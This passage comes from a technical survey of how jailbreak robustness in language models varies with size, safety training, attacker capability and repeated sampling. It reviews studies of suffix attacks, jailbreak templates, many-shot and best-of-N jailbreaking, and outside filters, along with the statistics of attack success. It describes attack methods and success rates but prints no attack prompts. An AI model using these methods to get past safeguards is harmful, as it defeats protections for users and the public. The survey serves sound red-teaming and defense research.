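Doubling the suffix length used in training should therefore offset a fourfold increase in the length of the attacker's suffix. They proved a bound of this form for a much simpler model that performs linear regression. In the chat models, the ratio was strongly correlated with GCG's success rate in all five cases, but for other suffix attacks the correlation was often weak or absent. In some of those cases, training had already reduced the success rate almost to zero. Training Llama 3 8B also took less time with shorter suffixes, about 13 hours with 20-token suffixes compared with 20 hours with 50-token ones.

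Fu and colleagues confirm that adversarial training can protect refusals as well as classifications. Their models were all about the same size, so the study does not show whether larger chat models learn from fewer examples, as larger classifiers did.

### The offense-defense slope

Developers and attackers can both spend more on computation, so robustness partly depends on which side gains more from it. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If *D* is the defender's computation and *A* is the attacker's, the relationship is roughly

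*A* = *c* × *D*<sup>*m*</sup>

where *c* sets the overall level and *m* is the offense-defense slope. Each time the defender doubles *D*, the attacker has to multiply *A* by 2<sup>*m*</sup> to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double too. Below 1, the attacker can keep pace with less than a doubling.

If the slope is 0.5, a defender who doubles spending forces the attacker to spend about 41% more. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times as much as at the start, and the attacker is spending 32 times as much.

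The slope was below 1 at every Pythia size on the spam task. It was worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or position that training had not covered. Gleave's 2024 talk had described the relationship as proportional (a slope of 1), so the final results were less favorable to defenders than the early ones.

The slope does not show whether the attacker or the defender uses more compute in total. Gleave notes that adversarial training took orders of magnitude more compute than the attacks. That comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage in one respect, because the defender trains only once, while the measured attack compute covers a single input. Attacking a million inputs would take a million times as much compute, unless one suffix worked on many of them.

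Larger Pythia models also took more compute to attack than smaller ones given the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Gleave was less optimistic in his 2024 talk. He argued that size does little to change the overall balance between attack and defense because larger models are also more valuable to attack.

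Both views extrapolate from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and a single defense. Howe and colleagues note that commercial developers probably use additional defenses, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs, and that more efficient ways of generating adversarial examples could change the slope. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a later interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes Gleave as pessimistic until recently about defenses against people who use AI to cause harm.

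### Later tests on chat models

The closest replication on chat models supports the refusal trend. In the ten-step test described earlier, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG succeeded less often against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than against the 0.5-billion one, with the 3-billion one in between at 81%. They did not exclude requests that a model would have granted anyway, which probably exaggerates the improvement. By contrast, the success rate of low-compute attacks in ordinary language fell only from 99% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

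With a stronger search, the advantage of size can be small. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) used another automated token search, which ran for hundreds of steps and succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama 3 8B and 83% against Llama 3 70B, so a nearly ninefold increase in size gave little protection. The larger model's responses were slightly more harmful on average (0.71 versus 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1). Ten steps may be enough to reveal a difference in how quickly models comply, but hundreds of steps break most refusals at either size.

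*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much steeper decline. GCG's success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 4.0% on GPT-OSS with 20 billion. Each model came from a different developer, and GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before answering, so size is only one possible cause of the decline. On harmful coding requests, the two smaller models were almost equally vulnerable, with success rates of 66.1% and 63.4%, compared with 12.3% for GPT-OSS.

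The grading method mattered as much as some of the differences between models. When the researchers counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, the success rate for the smallest model rose from 62.6% to 93.3%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of how this method can overstate an attack's success. A suffix optimized over 25 requests made Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters comply, but their responses were about unrelated subjects, such as fitness tips. A search for refusal phrases would have counted these responses as successful attacks, but on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the two models averaged only 0.05 and 0.03, compared with 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

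Larger models may be no more robust against an attacker who can change their activations, the numbers with which a model represents each token internally. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed activations to try to force models to produce an exact sequence of text. In models from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, an attacker had to control roughly 16 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output, and this ratio changed little with model size. Larger models represent each token with more numbers, so controlling one token's activations forces more output. At a ratio of 20, the attacker could dictate about 26 tokens in a model that uses 512 numbers per token and about 128 in one that uses 2,560. The experiment tested control over text in general, not refusals, and most attackers can change only the prompt.

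Later stages of training can also weaken resistance to suffixes, as they did for jailbreak templates in the Tulu 3 models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that training on example conversations cut GCG's success rate from 100% to 31%, but the last two stages raised it to 52% and then 54%.

Extra safety training had mixed effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had received additional reinforcement learning for safety. The additional training reduced the success rate of an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language from 98% to 75%, but raised the success rate of GCG from 36% to 67%. They attribute the difference to the training examples, which contained attacks in natural language but no optimized suffixes. If safety training explains why refusals improved steadily with size in Qwen2.5, the same trend may not hold in a model family trained on different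 attacks.

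## Natural-language jailbreaks and the capability of attacker and target

Many jailbreaks use ordinary language instead of optimized text. An attacker might give a professional reason for a harmful request, set it in a story, or spread it over several turns. These attacks don't require access to the model's parameters, but they work only if the target accepts the framing. A larger model might be better at recognizing the purpose behind the framing, or it might just be better at following the framing.

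### Size within a model family

In an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make Anthropic models say harmful things, a kind of testing called red teaming. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four types: a plain language model, one with a prompt encouraging good behavior, one that generated 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful, and one trained on human preferences with reinforcement learning. Across 38,961 attacks, only the type trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack successfully as model size increased.

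Even that trend appears in scores from a preference model, which rates how harmless a reply is, but the attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The preference model's scores also favor the reinforcement-learning models, because those models were trained to score well on it. Each was trained with a preference model of its own size, so the largest was also trained with the largest preference model. The human ratings have problems too, since four raters agreed only weakly about which attacks had succeeded (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

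In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, using 510 harmful requests. They found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, whose models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Attack success rates were similar within a family but very different between families, so they concluded that training data and methods affect robustness far more than size does.

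*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) found the opposite within two model families. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first stated plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The last column shows the templated requests that the model neither clearly refused nor clearly complied with.

| Model | Complied with plain request | Complied with template | Unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
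| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |

These rates include requests that a model complied with without any attack, but the trend remains when they are excluded. The attack success rates for the three Qwen2.5 models would then be about 67%, 46% and 11%, assuming that every request that worked in plain form also worked inside a template.

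The larger models resisted the templates mainly because they were less likely to comply before the attack. The templates' effect on them was only slightly smaller, multiplying the odds of compliance by about 8 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by about 11 for the 7-billion one. Across all twelve models that Pal tested, the multiplier ranged from about 6 to 18. De Marez and colleagues found something similar for facts, where larger models kept giving true answers mostly because they favored them more strongly to begin with.

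The range of model sizes doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, since Qwen2.5's rate fell from 51% to 13% within the range that Mazeika and colleagues covered. One possible reason is that Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through commercial hosting services, with different sampling settings. Another is that Pal's templates were all fixed in advance, whereas several HarmBench methods adapt to the target and might find weaknesses that a fixed template misses. Pal's results also include exceptions to the size trend. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, complied with 25.4% of the templated requests, less than half the rate of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, complied with 41.0%, though it uses only about 13 billion of them for each token.

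Smaller comparisons are inconclusive. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the rank correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The paper concludes that size does not predict robustness. This is too strong, because with only seven models, even a correlation of −0.75 would have missed the usual threshold for significance.

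The seven models also came from five developers, whose training differed enough to hide an effect of size. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are about the same size, but their attack success rates were 62.0% and 29.2%. The grading is also uncertain, because Niloy and Rahaman did not check their judge model against human labels. A simpler judge that searched for refusal phrases gave Llama 3.1 8B a rate of 40.8%, compared with 18.4% from the judge model, mainly because it missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes.

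Robustness may also be lowest at middle sizes. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attack success peaked at 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. They suggest that capability affects how well a model follows a complex attack and how well it infers malicious intent, but they did not test this. Their attacks used each model's internals to optimize a prompt and then converted the result into text, so they were not purely linguistic. The type of attack can change which models look weakest. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was the most vulnerable of the seven that Niloy and Rahaman tested, but the success rate of JailBound's optimized attacks against it (50.1%) was the lowest among the eleven JailBound models with 6 to 9 billion parameters.

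### Chance differences between training runs

As with Pythia, most comparisons of size use one pretraining run for each size, so chance differences between runs can look like an effect of scale. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences in models with 1 billion parameters. The researchers used 25 pretraining datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then gave each pretrained model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and sampled 20 responses from each of the resulting 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

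Two models from the same pretraining run, called "twins", were jailbroken by nearly the same prompts. The correlation between their compliance rates on individual prompts was 0.984. For models from separate runs on the same data, it was 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. Repeating a run with the same seed, and so the same starting values and data order, produced a model that agreed with the original only slightly more than a model with a different seed did, apparently because of small differences in hardware and software.

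The jailbreak template that works best on one model is often not the best for another. Among 91 templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. A test that uses a few fixed templates may therefore favor one model size by luck.

The effect on overall success rates is smaller. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and found that a model from another run on the same data complied with them only about 7% less often. The pretraining run accounted for about 32% of the variation in average compliance between models, compared with 49% for the dataset. A modest difference between two single models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 71% to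 13% in Pal's study, though runs of much larger models may vary by a different amount.

### The capability gap

The success of a natural-language attack also depends on the attacker's skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models, with one model attacking the other. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that these models would not refuse to attack. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, such as persuasion and rewriting a request after each refusal. They had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

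Capability here means the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Attackers' success rose almost linearly with their scores. It correlated more strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology than with those in science and mathematics. This fits the idea that persuasion matters, although the test does not measure persuasion directly.

To compare attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues converted scores into log-odds:

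logit(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

A score of 50% becomes 0, a score of 90% becomes about 2.2 and a score of 99% becomes about 4.6, so differences near the top of the test count for more. If *A* is the attacker's score and *T* is the target's, the capability gap is

δ = logit(*A*) − logit(*T*)

For each target, they then fitted a straight line:

logit(attack success rate) = *k*δ + *b*

The slope *k* measures how strongly the success rate depends on the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. The median line across targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The table gives this line's predictions for the strongest attacker in the study, which scored about 62%, and for a human attacker with an assumed score of 89.8%.

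| Target's score | Attacker at 62% | Human attacker at 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 2% | 31% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 99% | below 0.1% | 0.7% |

This is the basis of the forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve.

For a separate fit, Panfilov and colleagues took the highest success rate that any attacker achieved on each target and plotted it against the target's own score. The curve had an *R*² of 0.83, meaning that it accounted for 83% of the variation, but this excluded four of the 29 targets: the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. These were the oldest Llama models in the study, and they were much more robust than their scores predicted. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 models refuse too readily, even when a request is harmless, and that Llama 3 8B had probably received adversarial training. Later Llama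 models followed the general trend.

Without the four excluded models, the curve describes only targets with ordinary safety training. It cannot show that capability matters more than training, because the excluded models are the clearest cases where training outweighed capability. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more safety work, so the curve may partly reflect that work. This could explain why HarmBench found that size made no difference among models with the same developer and similar training. The relationship still has some predictive value, since a curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI.

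### Whether the attacker stays the same

The forecast for humans assumes that the attacker's capability never changes and that humans score 89.8% on a test not designed to measure red-teaming skill. No study appears to have checked the forecast against human attackers.

Real attackers can improve by using newer models. In the table above, an attacker at 62% should succeed 9% of the time against a target at 80%. If the attacker switches to a model that also scores 80%, the predicted rate returns to 31%. A deployed model's capability stays the same while attackers improve, so its robustness should fall over time unless its developer updates it. Panfilov and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

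The forecast is best read as assuming that attackers' methods do not improve, because attackers can get better without becoming more capable in general. Better methods shifted the curve, and searching through a branching set of possible prompts worked best across large capability gaps. People can also reuse a trick that worked on one request for another, which the automated attackers did not do. A developer could train a fairly weak model specifically to break others, and its MMLU-Pro score would then understate its skill as an attacker, though models trained this way have often transferred poorly to newer targets.

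### Attacks that use in-context learning

Greater capability can also make a target easier to attack. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before making the real request. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Anil, Durmus and colleagues found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that, on several tasks, the attack did not work on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256.

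They described its effectiveness with a power law. If *L* is the average negative log-probability of the harmful response, so that a lower value means a more effective attack, then after *n* examples

*L* = *C* × *n*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*

*C* sets the starting level of *L*, α sets how quickly *L* falls as examples are added, and *K* is the lower limit of *L*. When *K* is zero, halving *L* takes 32 times as many examples if α is 0.2, but fewer than 6 times as many if α is 0.4. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a higher α and to need fewer examples.

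Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) suggests that larger models are more vulnerable because they are often better at in-context learning. Results on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve, which supports this explanation. The explanation also fits the finding by Kukreja and colleagues that random words in a prompt affect larger models more. However, the evidence on size comes from only one model family, whose sizes Anthropic has not published, and it measures the probability of particular responses, not how useful they were.

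Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the number of examples an attacker needed but did not reduce α, so a long enough prompt could still succeed. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) had better results when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B against this attack, using about 4,000 examples that included many-shot attacks ending in an appropriate response. This flattened the curve and nearly eliminated jailbreaks in prompts with up to 48 examples, and the model could still learn harmless patterns from a prompt. Faster in-context learning therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe. However, Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one model size, and a larger model might need more of this training.

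### Frontier models in late 2026

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. Each model faced two automated attacks. In the tree search, an attacker model tried several rewritings of a request and pursued the most promising ones. One-shot persuasion reframed the request once, without seeing the target's reaction. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful.

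| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Attempts that received any text in reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

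The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust, with the highest attack success rate. Attempts involving psychological manipulation succeeded against it 45.6% of the time, while Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as phishing and ransomware, where both Fable models had attack success rates near zero. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models, so the differences are not evidence that scale affects robustness.

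Franco used one Qwen model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1, because the first was no longer the strongest available. This change illustrates why it is unrealistic to assume a fixed attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success about equally for both methods, whereas the gap between the Fable models was far larger for persuasion. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the newer attacker could have been especially good at persuasion. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better supported because both faced the same attacker, and Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the three models however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 looked worse than Fable 5.1 when only one or two judges had to agree, and better when three or more did.

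Simple disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, a rate below 0.2% for both. In Niloy and Rahaman's tests on much smaller open models, disguised requests succeeded 62.3% of the time. Most of those successes were only partly harmful, but the 7.1% of responses rated fully harmful is still far above the rate for the two Anthropic models.

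Success rates against frontier models also depend heavily on the attack. Against Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published templates that Pal used succeeded 9.4% of the time, while prompts that Wu and colleagues had optimized on a Qwen model succeeded 36.2% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different requests and judges, but a low success rate for one attack does not show that other attacks would also rarely succeed.

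### Refusals and outside filters

A commercial service may block a harmful response even when the model itself would comply. Developers can place a separate classifier before the model to screen requests, or after it to screen responses. If *m* is the share of attacks that get the model to comply, and *f* is the share of those that the filters miss, then

success rate of the whole system = *m* × *f*

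If a model complies with 20% of attacks and its filters miss a tenth of the harmful responses, the system-level rate is 2%. An unfiltered model that complies with 2% of attacks has the same rate. The unfiltered model has much greater safety robustness as defined here, although users would see the same number of harmful responses from both.

Anthropic reports that classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2% in one case. The model itself was still as likely to continue the pattern set by the examples in a prompt. This weakness grows with model size, and a test of the whole service would have missed it.

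The results for the Fable models may include a similar effect. Fable 5 returned no text on 43.9% of attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. When Franco excluded empty replies, tree-search attacks succeeded against both models at almost the same rate, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage there came from empty replies. Franco did not determine whether the model or an outside filter produced them. Under persuasion, Fable 5's advantage remained among answered attempts, which is better evidence that the model itself was harder to persuade. This comparison is still imperfect, because excluding empty replies leaves a different set of requests for each model.

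Open models avoid most of this problem because researchers can run them without added filters. For closed models, no one can tell how much of an improvement came from the model unless developers report results with and without filters.

### The capability floor

A weak model may look safe because it cannot produce useful harmful content, a limit we call the capability floor. For example, when crowdworkers asked Anthropic's early models for private information, Ganguli and colleagues found that some replies complied but gave addresses that appeared to be invented, and so were useless.

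HarmBench mostly avoids this problem by counting a clear attempt as a success, so faulty malicious code counts as much as working code. For copyright requests, however, a program checks whether the response contains the protected text, and success rates on these requests rose in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that smaller models could not reproduce the text. This scoring rule can therefore create a trend with size even if models of every size are equally willing to comply.

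Counting attempts can cause the opposite error and make small models look more dangerous than they are. Almost a third of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's replies to Pal's templates were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, and the judge counted at least some of these as successes. If the judge had wrongly counted every unclear reply as a success, the model's corrected rate would fall from 70.8% to 39.7%, while the 72-billion-parameter model's would fall only from 12.6% to 11.2%. The smaller model would still be more vulnerable, but its rate would be 3.5 times the larger model's, down from 5.6 times.

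Willingness and ability can also change in opposite directions as models grow. Suppose an attack gets a small model to comply 60% of the time, but only a tenth of those responses are useful to the attacker. A large model complies 20% of the time, and four fifths of those responses are useful. The large model is more robust, yet it gives the attacker useful help 16% of the time, compared with 6% for the small one. Safety robustness depends on how often a model complies, but an estimate of possible harm needs the rate of useful help.

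Usefulness also depends on what an attacker could find elsewhere. In a small check, one of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several datasets. The researcher found answers to half of the requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, but to none of the sampled HarmBench requests that came with specific background material, such as details about a person to be deceived. A capable model could add most to what an attacker already has when answering requests of this last type, and Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on them than on other types of request.

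## What repeated sampling does to a low failure rate

The simple disguises that Franco tested on Opus 4.8 worked in fewer than 0.2% of attempts. That is the success rate for a single attempt, but most attackers can try again. A best-of-N sampling attack repeats a request in randomly varied forms, up to *N* times, and succeeds if any attempt works.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

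attack success rate after *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

| Attempts | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The model in the last column is one-tenth as likely to fail on any single attempt, so an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success. This holds whenever *p* is small, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is then close to e<sup>−*pN*</sup>, which depends only on the product of *p* and *N*. The tenfold gain in average-case safety is useful if a provider limits or monitors repeated requests. It matters less for an open model, which people can run privately as often as they like.

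### The original best-of-N study

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran this attack on the leading models of the time, making up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. Each attempt made small random changes to the characters of the request but kept it readable. A GPT-4o judge screened the responses, and the researchers checked the ones it flagged.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain form. Within 10,000 varied attempts per request, it complied at least once with 78% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from zero to 50%. Both models refused almost everything at first, so hardly any of the rise comes from requests they would have granted anyway.

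Repeating the plain request also breaks some refusals, because models usually choose their words partly at random. After 500 attempts, varying the text had a success rate between 3.5 and 22 times that of plain repetition on the strongest model from each of three developers. When the researchers sent a successful varied prompt again, it produced a harmful response only about 30% of the time. The attack seems to depend more on making many attempts than on finding a wording that works reliably.

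The study included a larger and a smaller model from both the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 lines.

| Attempts per request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.1% | 49.4% | 18.4% | 11.1% |
| 250 | 74.6% | 58.8% | 28.9% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 | 85.1% | 74.4% | 41.6% | 29.6% |
| 10,000 | 94.9% | 88.7% | 63.5% | 49.7% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were each more robust than the smaller model in the same line at every number of attempts. In both lines, an attacker needed about 1,000 attempts on the larger model to achieve what 250 achieved on the smaller one. OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of these models, and models in the same line can also differ in training.

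Training made a bigger difference elsewhere in the study. An ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 52% for a Llama of the same size defended by circuit breaking. This defense trains a model to disrupt its own harmful outputs. Claude 3 Opus, the top model of the generation before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with 92%.

Attackers can also reduce the number of attempts they need by combining repeated sampling with another method. When Hughes and colleagues added many-shot jailbreaking, they reached the same success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as with repeated sampling alone, using about a twenty-eighth of the attempts. Adding a method can therefore more than cancel a tenfold gain in safety.

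### Why success rises more slowly than the formula predicts

GPT-4o complied with 41.8% of the requests within 50 attempts. If every request were equally hard, *p* would be about 1.1%, and the formula would predict a success rate above 99.99% after 1,000 attempts, but the measured rate was 74.4%.

Hughes and colleagues found that the results for most models instead fit a power law:

−log(*ASR*) = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>

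Here *ASR* is the attack success rate after *N* attempts, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how quickly the success rate improves with more attempts. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(*ASR*) is almost equal to 1 − *ASR*, the share of requests that the attack has not yet broken. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides this unbroken share by about 10<sup>*b*</sup>, which is only 2.5 if *b* is 0.4. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though the predictions were consistently too low for the more vulnerable models.

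The power law comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* In the same data, they found that each request on its own follows the exponential formula. But the easy requests break early, so the rest are mostly hard, and progress slows.

Suppose half the requests have a *p* of 10% and the other half 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attack would have broken nearly all the easy requests but only about a tenth of the hard ones, for a total success rate of 55%. Putting the average *p* of about 5% into the formula would instead predict 99%.

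A smooth spread of difficulty can produce the power law itself. The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how a probability varies, with a density proportional to

*p*<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>β−1</sup>

The parameters α and β set its shape. When α is below 1, many requests have a *p* very close to zero. To find the average unbroken share after *N* attempts, multiply the density by (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> and integrate over *p*. The multiplication only changes the exponent of 1 − *p* from β − 1 to β + *N* − 1, so the result is a ratio of two integrals of the same kind:

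1 − *ASR* = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + *N*) / Γ(α + β + *N*)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large *N*, the second bracket approaches *N*<sup>−α</sup>, which gives

1 − *ASR* ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*<sup>−α</sup>

This is the fitted law at high success rates, with *b* = α and *a* = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β). The next table compares three hypothetical models, each with an average *p* of 0.5%.

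| Attempts | Every request at 0.5% | Beta, α = 1 | Beta, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 33% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 83% | 70% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 98% | 90% |

A test with one attempt per request could not distinguish these models. For a given average *p*, the simple formula gives an upper limit on the success rate over several attempts, because unequal difficulty always lowers that rate.

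The tenfold rule still holds if every request becomes ten times harder to break. But a developer could also cut the average tenfold by making nine requests in ten impossible to break and leaving the rest unchanged. The success rate would then never exceed 10%, however many attempts an attacker made. Readers can't tell from the average alone which kind of improvement made a model safer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved, more generally, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent *b* appears at large *N* exactly when the density of *p* near zero behaves like *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. The curve at large *N* therefore depends on the requests that are hardest to break, and a small test provides the least information about those requests.

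### Corrections from 2026

Making thousands of attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict the result from a small sample. The obvious method, estimating *p* for each request and putting it into the formula, gives predictions that are too low. A request that produces no failures in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, so the method predicts that it will never fail, but a request with a *p* of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts.

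Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request. They then extrapolated from the success rate at a small budget *n* to a larger budget *N*:

1 − *ASR*(*N*) ≈ [1 − *ASR*(*n*)] × (*n* / *N*)<sup>α</sup>

If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, this predicts 87% after 1,000 attempts. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, predictions from 100 attempts per request differed from the measured rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The success rate approaches 100% more slowly when α is smaller, although Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage.

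They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text did worse than a suffix attack on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two models could presumably change in the same way.

The Beta distribution does not always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case where attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests but only rarely for many others. It draws no conclusions beyond 100 attempts.

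Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve is not a true power law. He tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests, and ran two Qwen2.5 chat models to 10,000 attempts. A power law has a constant exponent, but the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of leveling off. Some of this rise would occur even if the original law were correct, because Biroli tracked 1 − *ASR*, which differs from −log(*ASR*) when success rates are low. But this difference can't explain an exponent above 2, since the exponents fitted to the original study were all below 0.5.

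In Biroli's model, the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve. This model has fewer requests with *p* near zero than a Beta distribution does, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any power law. When he extrapolated from 100 attempts to 10,000, his predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.7 on the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 on the 7-billion one. Forecasts based on a power law may therefore overestimate how many requests remain unbroken at large budgets.

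Biroli also offers an explanation for earlier reports that the power law gives way to an exponential. Any test uses a finite list of requests, so once only the hardest request is likely to survive repeated sampling, the average follows that request's exponential curve, whatever the wider population looks like.

The success rates in this study are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe, while a stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the same responses. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. False alarms accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. If every response were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would still produce an apparent success rate of 63% after 1,000 attempts. The exponent still drifted under the stricter judge, but up to 43 of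 the 400 requests never produced a response that this judge flagged.

### How the curve changes with model size

Schaeffer and colleagues published fitted values of *a* and *b* for the two pairs of siblings.

| Model | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 |

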